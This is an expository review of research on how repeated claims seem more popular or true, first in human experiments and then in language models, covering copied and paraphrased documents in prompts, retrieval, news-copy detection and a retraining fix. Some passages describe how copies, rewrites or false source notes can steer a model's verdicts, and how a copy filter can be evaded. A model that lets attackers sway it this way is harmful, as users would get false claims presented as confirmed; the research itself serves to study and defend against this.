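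Even that increase may not be a mistake, because the students believed the experimenters had picked the three comments at random from the discussion. Three random comments that all favour open space, whoever made them, suggest that few people in the room spoke against it. Jim might also have repeated himself because he sensed agreement.

In an experiment with identical copies, 305 students read an e-mail from a member of an invented Belgian party who wanted a more moderate position on reproductive rights. For about half of them, the e-mail appeared three times on the page, as if the mail program had duplicated it. These students estimated 44% support for the position in the party, compared with 38% among those who saw the e-mail once. The result held among the 271 students who correctly answered how many people had written and whether the statements were identical, so repetition affected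 even students who knew they were reading copies.

A later experiment with the same invented party found an increase of 20 points instead of 6. It used three rewordings of one argument, that the party was losing votes by being inflexible. Rewording may hide repetition better than copying does, but only about fifty people took part in that comparison, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

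To test whether familiarity was responsible, Weaver and colleagues had 196 students read either one or three comments about open space, then decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. After one comment, students recognised related words such as "tree" and "nature" 22 milliseconds faster than neutral words. After three comments from one person, the difference was 64 milliseconds. The repeated opinion was evidently more active in their minds, and the faster students also estimated more support for it. Response speed accounted for less than a fifth of the link between repetition and the estimates, but it is an indirect and noisy measure of familiarity, so familiarity's true share could be larger.

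### What people already know, and for how long it helps

The last row of the table shows no increase. The Harvard students knew that a moderate position on abortion was unusual among Republicans, and one member's repeated plea didn't change their estimate. Weaver and colleagues think that people who already know where a group stands can recognise the feeling of familiarity as misleading and discount it.

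They tested how long this protection lasts with 196 students at Princeton. Most students there opposed setting up professional schools, such as a law school. The participants read one or three statements in favour, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly students in general supported the idea. Before giving the rating, half of them spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article.

| | One statement | Three statements by one student | Three statements by three students |
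|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.83 | 3.48 | 3.96 |
| Rating after five minutes | 3.55 | 4.37 | 4.66 |

Repetition had no significant effect when students answered immediately, but it raised the rating by 0.82 points after five minutes. This fits a 1989 experiment in which Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read made-up names such as Sebastian Weisdorf. People knew why the names seemed familiar right after reading the list, but a day later they judged some of the names to be famous.

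The top row of the Princeton table also shows that students who answered immediately hardly reacted to three different supporters. They seem to have relied on what they knew about the campus and ignored everything they had just read, including some real evidence. So the experiment doesn't show that people with prior knowledge distinguish one supporter repeating a claim from several supporters making it.

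Forgetting who said what can cause the same error. In 1978, Myron Rothbart and colleagues showed people names paired with traits, such as "John is creative", and repeated some of the pairs. People who saw 16 pairs kept track of the individuals, but people who saw 64 confused one person's repeated trait with a trait that many people shared. Weaver and colleagues found their effect among people who remembered the number of speakers correctly, so forgetting can add to the effect but isn't necessary for it.

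All of these experiments measured how popular an opinion seemed. People often treat popularity as a sign of truth, but they don't have to. One person's repeated arguments did not persuade the students in Harkins and Petty's study, although they may also have known that few of their fellow students wanted exams.

### Four articles that cite one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) measured belief in the claim itself. *The Illusion of Consensus* starts with an analysis of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of the blogs relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had never done research on them. A reader who visited ten such blogs would find a lot of agreement, often with a single source behind it.

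In the first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group of 80 read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one article that said it wouldn't. A second group read the same five articles, except that the four that predicted improvement all cited the same expert. A third group read just one article on each side. The articles differed in wording but contained the same information. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

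The second group's ratings were 13 points higher than the third's, although both groups had one expert on each side and readers who counted each expert once would have given the same ratings. The second group's ratings were only 2 points lower than those of the group with four different experts. The table shows this comparison for all five experiments, each with 240 new participants. Gains are in points above the group that read one text on each side.

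| Experiment | Gain from four sources | Gain from one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, after recalling the sources | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, people who had called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| A bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Poor memory can't explain the result. Most people could pick the experts they had read about out of a list of ten names, and the pattern was the same among those who made no mistakes.

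A more charitable explanation is that readers trust journalists to choose their sources well. If four reporters all call the same economist, she may be the best person to ask. To test this, Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students who had no expertise and had been told to cite sources. The gain from the repeated source hardly changed. The students could still have picked the source they found most convincing, so their choice may carry a little information, but it should carry much less than three additional economic institutes would.

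Yousif and colleagues then asked people to identify the experts before giving their rating. In the full data, ratings did not differ significantly between one source and four. When the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in each group, a partial discount appeared, both in this experiment and in a repeat of it. Ordinary significance tests give too many false positives after such trimming, so the evidence for this discount is weaker than it looks, even with the replication.

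In the fourth experiment, people first said whether they would find several articles more believable if each cited a different source or if all cited the same one. Half chose different sources, a third thought it made no difference, and 16% preferred the shared source. Even among those who chose different sources, the repeated expert produced 14 of the 20 points. Yousif and colleagues conclude that people fail to apply a principle they accept. But the comparison had only about 40 people per group, too few to detect a 6-point difference reliably. Some of these people may well have partly applied the principle.

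### When people do prefer separate sources

The results were very different in the bear experiment, where the articles reported whether a bear had appeared on a high school campus and quoted students who said it had or hadn't. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one witness quoted in four articles raised it by only 4, so people don't just count articles.

Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know, such as economic forecasts. Anyone on the campus could have seen a bear without any expertise. But the experiment also changed how independent the sources seemed, because four witnesses would each have seen the bear themselves, while four economists may all have read the same government statistics.

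Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes developed this second explanation in 2022, arguing that the illusion arises because people are unsure whether the original sources are independent. On this view, readers of the articles about Japan had no strong reason to prefer four economists to one. The formula for the effective number of reports supports this explanation. If the errors of four economists have a correlation of 0.6, their reports count as 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent reports, so a careful reader should be only slightly more confident after hearing from four economists than from one.

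Connor Desai and her colleagues ran four experiments. They found the illusion again when they left the relationship between the original sources unclear. When they stressed that the sources had relied on separate data, people gave more weight to a claim with several sources than to one with a single repeated source. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* quotes Connor Desai as saying that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources "used evidence to arrive at their conclusions".

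The important wording therefore seems to be about the experts' evidence. Participants in Yousif and colleagues' experiments already knew how many experts there were, and being asked to recall their names didn't tell them whether the experts had used the same data. A reader has much more reason to count four separate pieces of evidence after reading "four economists, each with a separate survey of firms" than after reading four unfamiliar names.

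This explanation accounts for only part of the 2019 results. Suspecting that economists share their data is a reason to gain little confidence from four of them, but it doesn't justify gaining 13 points from one economist whose opinion appears four times. If readers had applied the suspicion consistently, both gains would have been small, but both were large.

The preference for separate sources also varies a lot between people. In 2025, Alister and colleagues showed participants mock social media posts about claims such as "narcissists are more politically engaged", with posts citing either different experts or the same one. On average, participants were slightly more confident when the posts cited different experts, but only 23% of participants consistently preferred different experts. The average also hid a split like this in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments with numbers.

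### Two mechanisms with different cures

A repeated claim can become more convincing because it is familiar or because people mistakenly infer that its sources are independent. Familiarity can have this effect without any belief about the sources. The students who saw three copies of one e-mail, for example, didn't think that three people had written it. A person who makes the mistaken inference thinks about the sources, or at least takes a position on them, and gives the repeated one too much credit.

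The bear experiment suggests that familiarity alone can't explain the illusion of consensus. Readers saw the claim about the bear as often as other readers saw the claim about Japan, so familiarity should have raised confidence about equally. Confidence rose 4 points instead of 11 to 13. Readers may have discounted the feeling of familiarity because its cause was so obvious, as Weaver and colleagues believe happened with the Republicans. But to do that, they had to notice that all four articles depended on one witness, which is already reasoning about sources.

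The two mechanisms also differ in timing. Familiarity should mislead people more after a delay, when they still have the feeling but have forgotten its cause, and the Princeton results fit this. A mistaken inference can occur immediately. In the experiments on Japan's economy, people made the error right after reading, while they could still name the experts.

If the manager who heard three warnings about her supplier is making a mistaken inference, the remedy is to tell her about the sources, for example that all three colleagues got the story from one analyst, or that a second analyst worked from separate bank records. The hint in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment helped in this way, by directing people's attention to what the intermediaries had done.

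Information about sources should help less against familiarity, because knowing that a sentence is a copy doesn't make it harder to read. The manager would do better to write down her estimate after the first warning and read the later ones with that number in front of her. She could also ask someone to remove the duplicates before she sees them, which would prevent familiarity from building up but wouldn't protect her from three warnings that make different arguments based on the same faulty ledger.

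## Repetition effects in language models compared with people, 2023 to 2026

A claim can feel familiar to a person only if some trace of the first reading remains in memory. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from its context, which is the text in front of it, and its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. By itself, it keeps no trace of one conversation when the next begins. A repeated claim can therefore influence it either because all the copies are in the context or because the model learned from them during training.

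In the first case, there is no delay between exposure and test. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) note in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* that in people, a longer wait between reading a statement and rating it usually weakens the illusory truth effect. However, repetition misled the Princeton students only after a five-minute wait. A model with three copies of a warning in its context can compare them word for word, so if it gives the copies extra weight, forgetting can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that each copy adds text supporting the same answer, and next-token prediction has no separate step for removing duplicates.

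*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes an experiment on the second case, in which existing models were trained further on text about a set of facts, with between 10% and 100% of the passages stating a plausible falsehood. The models' beliefs flipped much more often as this share rose, according to a summary by Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, which also notes that the experiment did not compare copies with independent sources. Learning from frequency is sensible if the passages come from separate writers, so this result alone doesn't show a bias. Griffin and his co-authors considered exposing a model to statements through training, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school than like the standard human experiment. Most of the comparison with people therefore concerns repetition within one context.

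### GPT-3 and a thousand people

Griffin and colleagues wrote 100 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland", and gave them to 1,000 people in the UK and 1,000 participants simulated by OpenAI's GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance on a scale from 1 to 6, then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. GPT-3 retained nothing from the first round, so its second prompt began with the earlier statements and its ratings.

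The table shows how much an earlier encounter with a statement changed its later rating. It covers statements in the middle of the scale that were first rated for a different quality.

| Second rating | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.26 | +0.54 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Only the truth ratings show a statistically significant change. The other three ratings control for the mere exposure effect, in which people respond more favourably to anything they have met before. A rise in all four ratings would have indicated a general preference for familiar things rather than a specific effect on belief.

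In both samples, repetition had less effect on statements that already seemed true. According to the fitted equations, a statement that people first rated 2 for truth gained about 0.49 points, while one they rated 5 gained 0.04. GPT-3's gains were 0.81 and 0.27. The estimates for GPT-3 are too imprecise to establish that repetition affected it more than people, and they varied more from statement to statement. GPT-3 also rated many of the statements differently than people did. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, while people gave it 2.0.

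Repetition had no effect on people or GPT-3 when they rated the same statement for truth in both rounds. In people, thinking about accuracy at the first encounter seems to prevent the illusion. But GPT-3 had its earlier rating in the prompt and could have copied it, so this similarity is less informative.

Griffin and his co-authors suggest several explanations for the main result. GPT-3's internal activity might reflect that it has already processed a statement, which could act somewhat like fluency in people. Alternatively, people's writing might contain traces of the illusory truth effect, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The model could also have picked up a pattern that wasn't in its training text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so although GPT-3 and people responded alike, they may have done so for different reasons.

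### Four models reading a news feed

Later models don't consistently reproduce GPT-3's behaviour. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four models with the same 100 statements, presented as social media posts. In the first phase, a model played a user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts each and could comment, reshare or do nothing. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once. In the second phase, with the feeds still in its context, the model rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

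The table shows the average difference between repeated and new statements.

| Rating | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues find a different pattern for each model. They conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose the most. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which looks like a mere exposure effect. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important, less interesting and less cheerful. GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings did not change significantly, but its other ratings fell, which they interpret as mild scepticism or habituation. Habituation seems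 the better description, because a person who has seen the same post five times might also find it less interesting without believing it any less.

The case for Gemma is weaker than it looks from the averages. Bouleimen and her co-authors separately analyzed statements that a model rated 4, the middle of the scale, when they were new. Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings of these statements by about 0.89 points and its importance ratings by nearly as much, about 0.85. Even in the averages, Gemma's sentiment ratings rose considerably, while the people in the 2023 experiment showed a reliable change only in their truth ratings.

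The experiment produced 336,000 ratings, but many were near-duplicates. The researchers ran every trial three times and tested the three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at two levels of randomness. Rerunning a trial or changing the randomness made little difference to the answers. Counting each combination of model, type of rating, statement and feed once leaves about 64,000 ratings. The choice of other posts in the feed accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as the statements themselves. Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together explained only 6%.

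### Repeated text or several sources

Neither of these experiments attributed the repetitions to different sources or included a claim that contradicted the repeated statement. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) added both a rival claim and named sources. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using invented people, organisations, buildings and events so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

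A typical prompt contained two tables about the same invented person that differed in only one detail, such as her nationality. The model had to choose between the two nationalities, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each. They ran every prompt with the tables in both orders. When each claim appeared once, the models generally favored claims from government agencies over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users.

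The researchers then compared one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three layouts. The table below shows how many percentage points each layout shifted the models' preferences, compared with a single table from one user.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Copies of the table | Sources | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table credited to two users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
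| Two tables credited to the same user | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Two tables credited to two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |

The middle row should show no shift, while a second user who agrees might deserve some weight. But the models gave a lot of weight to the second copy and little to the second user. Once the table appeared twice, naming another user added only 3.9 points. All 13 models preferred the social media claim in both two-table layouts and the government's claim in the one-table layout.

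The middle row shows that most of the 33.9-point shift came from repeated text, not from deference to a majority. This is persuasion bias in the strict sense, because the prompt showed that both copies had the same source. The models did give sources some weight, since repetition had a stronger effect when neither claim had a named source.

The test probably produced larger shifts than ordinary use would. Both answers were equally plausible, the models had no relevant knowledge, and they had to choose without first writing out any reasoning, so a fairly weak cue could decide the answer. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that other test methods could give different results.

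### A warning and a retrained model

The researchers also told the models to work out which sources supported each answer and how credible those sources were, and that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This instruction reduced the effect of repetition, and did so more when one user repeated a claim than when two users agreed, as it should. But in most cases, it didn't restore the models' original preferences between sources.

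Retraining worked better. Schuster and his co-authors took a small model, Gemma-3-4B, kept one copy of it unchanged and trained another to give the same answers with or without repetition. Suppose the unchanged model gives the government's answer a probability of 70% when each claim appears once, and 40% when the rival claim appears twice. Training pushes the second model towards 70% in both cases. The quantity it minimises is

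loss = 0.2 × D(once) + 0.8 × D(repeated)

Here D measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities are from those of the unchanged model, which sees each claim once. In D(once), the trained model also sees each claim once, and in D(repeated), it sees one of them twice. The D(once) term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, and the D(repeated) term removes the influence of the extra copy. A short final stage of training used only D(once).

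The training examples involved newspapers and private individuals, while the test involved government agencies and social media users. Before retraining, repetition shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points when a government agency's claim competed with a claim that had no named source. Retraining reduced this shift by 79.2%, to 9.55 points. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept about 72.5% of that preference. When government agencies competed with social media users, the shift from repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the small preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

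These results combine retraining with a prompt that told the model to consider its sources, so they can't be attributed to retraining alone. The training used only exact copies of tables and a single small model, and the researchers don't know whether the method would work in realistic settings. The training examples also never showed two different sources agreeing, so they taught the model to disregard a second copy but not to give a second independent source more weight.

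### Paraphrases against separate documents

Many AI systems search for documents and put them into a model's context before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents they find are more likely to repeat an argument in different words than to contain identical tables. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. He recorded a model's initial answer, then gave the model up to ten documents that opposed that answer. These were separate documents in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

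| Model | Changed its answer after separate documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Ten separate documents should contain more evidence than ten versions of one, so they should change a careful reader's mind more often. Because the averages cover about 200 questions, chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but the differences were in the same direction for all four models.

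Another language model wrote the paraphrases. This could explain part of their advantage, since Schuster and colleagues cite earlier findings that models favour text generated by language models. If this were the whole explanation, paraphrases should have been more persuasive from the start, but separate documents were more effective when Llama had read only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them later. Models that changed their answers also needed fewer separate documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2).

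Naphade concludes that models follow simple cues, such as how often a point appears, instead of weighing evidence. His other results support this only in part. When the context already contained one document on each side, Llama changed its answer less often, and separate documents kept more of their influence than paraphrases did, though paraphrases remained stronger in some of the smaller models. Asking models to reason step by step changed their answer probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. When asked which document's removal would change its decision most, Llama was right only 26% of the time, so its explanations are a poor guide to whether repetition affected an answer.

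Repetition can also have almost no effect. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about invented events and gave them documents that all supported the same answer. With one document, the models answered between 53% and 73% of the questions correctly. Five exact copies or five paraphrases changed this very little. Five documents of different kinds, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, raised the range to between 77% and 88%.

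This is consistent with the other results because the tasks were different. In Ross and colleagues' study, the models only had to find an undisputed answer, and a second copy of a passage doesn't make the answer much easier to find. In Naphade's study, the models had to decide whether to abandon an answer, and in Schuster's they had to choose between two claims. Repetition seems to matter more when a model has to judge a claim than when it only has to find an answer.

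### Where models resemble people

The table compares the results for models with what earlier experiments found in people. The last column shows whether researchers gave people and models the same test.

| Question | People | Models | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do repeated statements seem truer? | Yes | Clearly for GPT-3, Gemma and Qwen, slightly for Llama, not for GPT-5-nano | Only with GPT-3 |
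| Does repetition affect only truth ratings? | Yes, among the four ratings tested | Yes for GPT-3, but not for later models | Only with GPT-3 |
| Does one repeated source count almost as much as several? | Often, but not in the reports about a bear | Yes, in all 13 models tested with tables | No |
| Does a warning help? | A hint nearly removed the error in Bonn | Somewhat | No |
| Does a delay change the effect? | Yes | No equivalent within a single context | No |
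| Do individuals differ? | Yes, widely | Models differ, but reruns of one model barely do | No |

The human and model figures in the third row are similar. In the first experiment on Japan's economy, one expert cited four times had 87% as much effect as four experts. In the test with tables, one user's repeated claim had 89% as much effect as the same claim from two users. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the human figure comes from ratings of agreement with a forecast, while the model figure comes from answer probabilities about invented facts. The human ratio was also far lower in the reports about a bear.

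Only Griffin and colleagues collected human data for a direct comparison. Bouleimen and colleagues reused Griffin's statements but showed the repeated one five times instead of once, in a different setting and on a different scale, so Gemma's gain of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for people, doesn't show that Gemma is more susceptible. Schuster and Naphade both use published human studies to compare their results with the illusory truth effect. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Begg and colleagues in which repetition outweighed a source's credibility for people too, which is the closest human parallel to their result.

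The difference in the fourth row also calls for caution, because the people in Bonn had enough information to calculate the right answer, whereas the models received a general instruction about credibility and had no correct answer to calculate. People might have done no better with the same instruction, or models might respond more to a full account of where each copy came from.

Techniques that work on people can have the opposite effect on models. Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an opinion become harder to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports a loosely similar test, in which models had to give a confidence score with each answer. Requiring the score made models easier to persuade, on average, in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The contrast is only suggestive, because giving a score is not the same as repeating an opinion.

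The evidence also comes mostly from small or superseded models. The models in the news-feed experiment were all small, and the 13 models tested with tables belong to families that have since been replaced. Repetition affected even the largest of the 13, which has 72 billion weights. Naphade fitted a rough formula to ten models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that larger models changed their answer probabilities less in response to documents. The formula puts the average change about a third lower at 70 billion weights than at 1 billion. But it covers responses to documents in general, so a larger model could be less affected by repetition and still be no better at telling it from independent evidence.

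## Whether language models take copies for confirmations, 2026

When the same story appears in three newspapers, it may be the work of three reporters or of one news agency. To test whether a language model can tell these cases apart, an experiment has to vary both whether the reports share a source and whether the prompt reveals this. Metales and colleagues varied both in a preprint that names no journal or conference. They were concerned with models that keep learning from the news, where a false claim from one source can appear many times.

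The study began by measuring how often news outlets copy each other. A program compared five-word sequences in 200,000 English articles, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019, and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many matching articles. The program also can't recognise completely reworded stories.

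Metales and colleagues examined 150 of the linked pairs and concluded that 123 were copies. In 52 of these, both outlets carried the same agency story. In 40 they had the same owner, and in most of the rest one outlet had licensed the article or both had reproduced a press release. The other 27 pairs shared only standard text such as login notices. Removing such text eliminated most of the false links and left the 18.9% unchanged. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers independently checked 100 pairs from the study and agreed every time on whether a pair involved copying.

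### Three reprints of one story

Metales and colleagues then asked four models to judge claims about invented people, such as that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. They gave the models one or more short reports of each claim, each under the name of an invented newspaper, and asked whether the claim was true or false. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
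|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they couldn't have known anything about these people. The percentages therefore measure trust in the reports, and a judge that recognised copies would trust three of them about as much as one. The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, clearly trusted three copies more. When three copies replaced a single report, Llama 3.2 changed its verdict to "true" on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4 on 55, and neither changed any verdict in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim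 after one report, so repetition could raise its acceptance rate only slightly.

Copies also influenced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four judges, but requiring a true-or-false answer hid most of the effect. With only those two options, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked much less susceptible, and its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies, and was unsure about nearly all the others.

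In the third row of the table, all three copies of a claim came from one newspaper, which separates the effect of repetition from that of the number of outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted none of these claims, so it was responding to the variety of outlets. Phi4 responded to both repetition and variety. Schuster and colleagues found that a second source hardly mattered, but their models had to choose between two conflicting claims, while the models in the table had only one claim to accept or reject. That may explain some of the difference.

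Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% when the prompt contained three copies and seven reports about other people. With ten copies it accepted only 61%, even excluding answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Identical text in many places may look suspicious. phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted three identical reports less often when the reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, which would not normally publish the same words.

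Prior knowledge gave the models some protection. When a false claim contradicted a well-known fact, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. But the models were just as reluctant to accept true reports that a well-known fact had changed.

### When the prompt reveals the source

In other versions of the test, the prompt contained a note about where the reports came from or a table listing each report's original source.

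| Three reports, with added information | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, no information | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Copies, note that all reprint one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Copies, table of original sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Copies, false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Different wordings, note that all rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

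The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Llama 3.2 responded better to the table, even though the table only listed the same wire-story number beside each newspaper, without any stated conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash also responded more to the table than to the note.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected after reading the note and accepted no claims. The note only reduces three reports to one, and the model had accepted 64% of claims when given one report, so a judge that counted the wire story once would have gone back to about 64%. Gemini also rejected every true claim about an invented person.

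The result again depends on which answers are allowed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note, and for 89% of claims after a single report without one. The two results are close, as they should be. Much of the overcorrection therefore comes from forcing an unsure model to answer "false". A system that has to accept or reject each claim would still overcorrect.

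Gemini 2.5 Pro was also selective about which notes it followed. A false note that the copies were independent didn't raise its acceptance. This protects it against a source that vouches for itself, but anyone who can attach a "one wire story" label to true reports could make the model reject them.

### Showing one report from each chain

Because the note didn't help the two small judges, Metales and colleagues tried removing copies before the judge saw them. A program groups reports with similar text into chains, and the judge reads only the earliest report in each chain. Similarity is only an estimate of which reports share a source. Two articles based on the same press release, for example, can end up in different chains.

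The researchers first simulated a month of news in which a small model learned whatever claims a judge accepted. Each copied lie had one original report and ten copies. Showing the judges only one report from each chain of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It also reduced the share of true claims they accepted, by at most 4.2 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least, since removing copies doesn't help when a judge already accepts the lie from the first report.

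The program linked 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals, but it is still likely to miss some when there are many. If it misses copies independently of one another, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Each missed copy looks like a new source, so someone spreading a lie gains by sending more copies.

Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and this program linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on the idea that a reporter who covers an event independently usually finds new names, figures or quotations. The test treats a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, figures and quotations are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 was instructed to add invented details, the test caught 74% of its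 rewrites.

In a final experiment, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The table shows the share of claims that the two small judges accepted.

| Type of claim | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| False, exact copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
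| False, reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, two sources that coordinate | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The second row makes the filter look better than it is, because the researchers placed these lies in chains of articles that the same detector had found earlier, so it was almost certain to find them again. The rows for reworded copies don't have this problem, but they depend on only 20 sets of rewrites, all by one model. Rewrites by human journalists are harder to catch. The test for new details recognised only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that journalists had based on a common source, because a reporter who rewrites a press release usually adds some names and figures. The filter also doesn't help when two sources agree on a lie and write it up separately.

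The filter reduced the share of true claims that the judges accepted, by 2.4 points for phi4 and by about 10 points for Llama 3.2, or nearly a third of the true claims it had been accepting. Llama 3.2 had accepted many true claims because it saw several copies of them, and the filter removed those copies along with the copies of the lies. The filter still helped Llama 3.2 when lies spread by exact copying, reducing the proportion of false claims among those it accepted from 36% to 9%. When the lies came from coordinating sources, that proportion rose from 23% to 30%, because Llama 3.2 accepted fewer true claims but no fewer false ones.

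Counting chains is a poor substitute for a judge. In the simulation, half of the true claims came from a single source, so a rule that required two chains rejected them. The rule still accepted 57% of the copied lies, about as many as expected given the copies the detector missed.

### How far a message moves a model

Gemini 2.5 Flash believed a single report, while phi4 needed three, which suggests that models differ in how much weight they give a message relative to their own earlier opinion. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also a preprint, Kawada and Kellis (2026) propose a formula for these weights, which they tested in over ten million trials with twelve models.

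They start with the probabilities that a model gives to different answers before it receives any message. A message then proposes one answer, which may come from a calculator, another model or a user. For the proposed answer compared with any other, the formula is

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + tilt

The tilt is how strongly the message pushes the model toward the answer it proposes, and w is the weight that the model's earlier opinion keeps. Under Bayes' rule w is 1, because new evidence is added to what one already knew. The tilt should then depend only on how reliable the source is and how likely it is to make that particular mistake. Kawada and Kellis measured w in nine models on arithmetic problems and found values between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine gave up much of their earlier opinion as soon as a message arrived.

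To see how this affects repetition, suppose a model has a w of 0.4 and initially gives a wrong answer odds of 1 to 20 against the right one, which is a log-odds of about −3. It then receives several messages proposing the wrong answer, each with a tilt of 2. The table shows the result of reapplying the formula after each message, alongside the result of correct updating.

| Messages received | Model with w = 0.4 | Correct if the messages are copies | Correct if they are independent |
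|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −1 | 5 |
| Very many | 3.3 | −1 | Grows without limit |

The model switches to the wrong answer after one message, whereas a rational reader would still prefer the right one. Each further message moves it only 40% as far as the one before, because the model discounts its existing opinion, including the effect of earlier messages. Kawada and Kellis likewise found that successive messages have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

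A model can therefore discount repetitions without detecting them. The numbers in the second column are the same whether the messages are copies or independent, so the model gives too much weight to copies and, after enough messages, too little to independent evidence. An experimenter who tested only copies might see the shrinking effect and conclude that the model had detected the repetition. The formula also can't explain why phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, because the log-odds in the table never fall.

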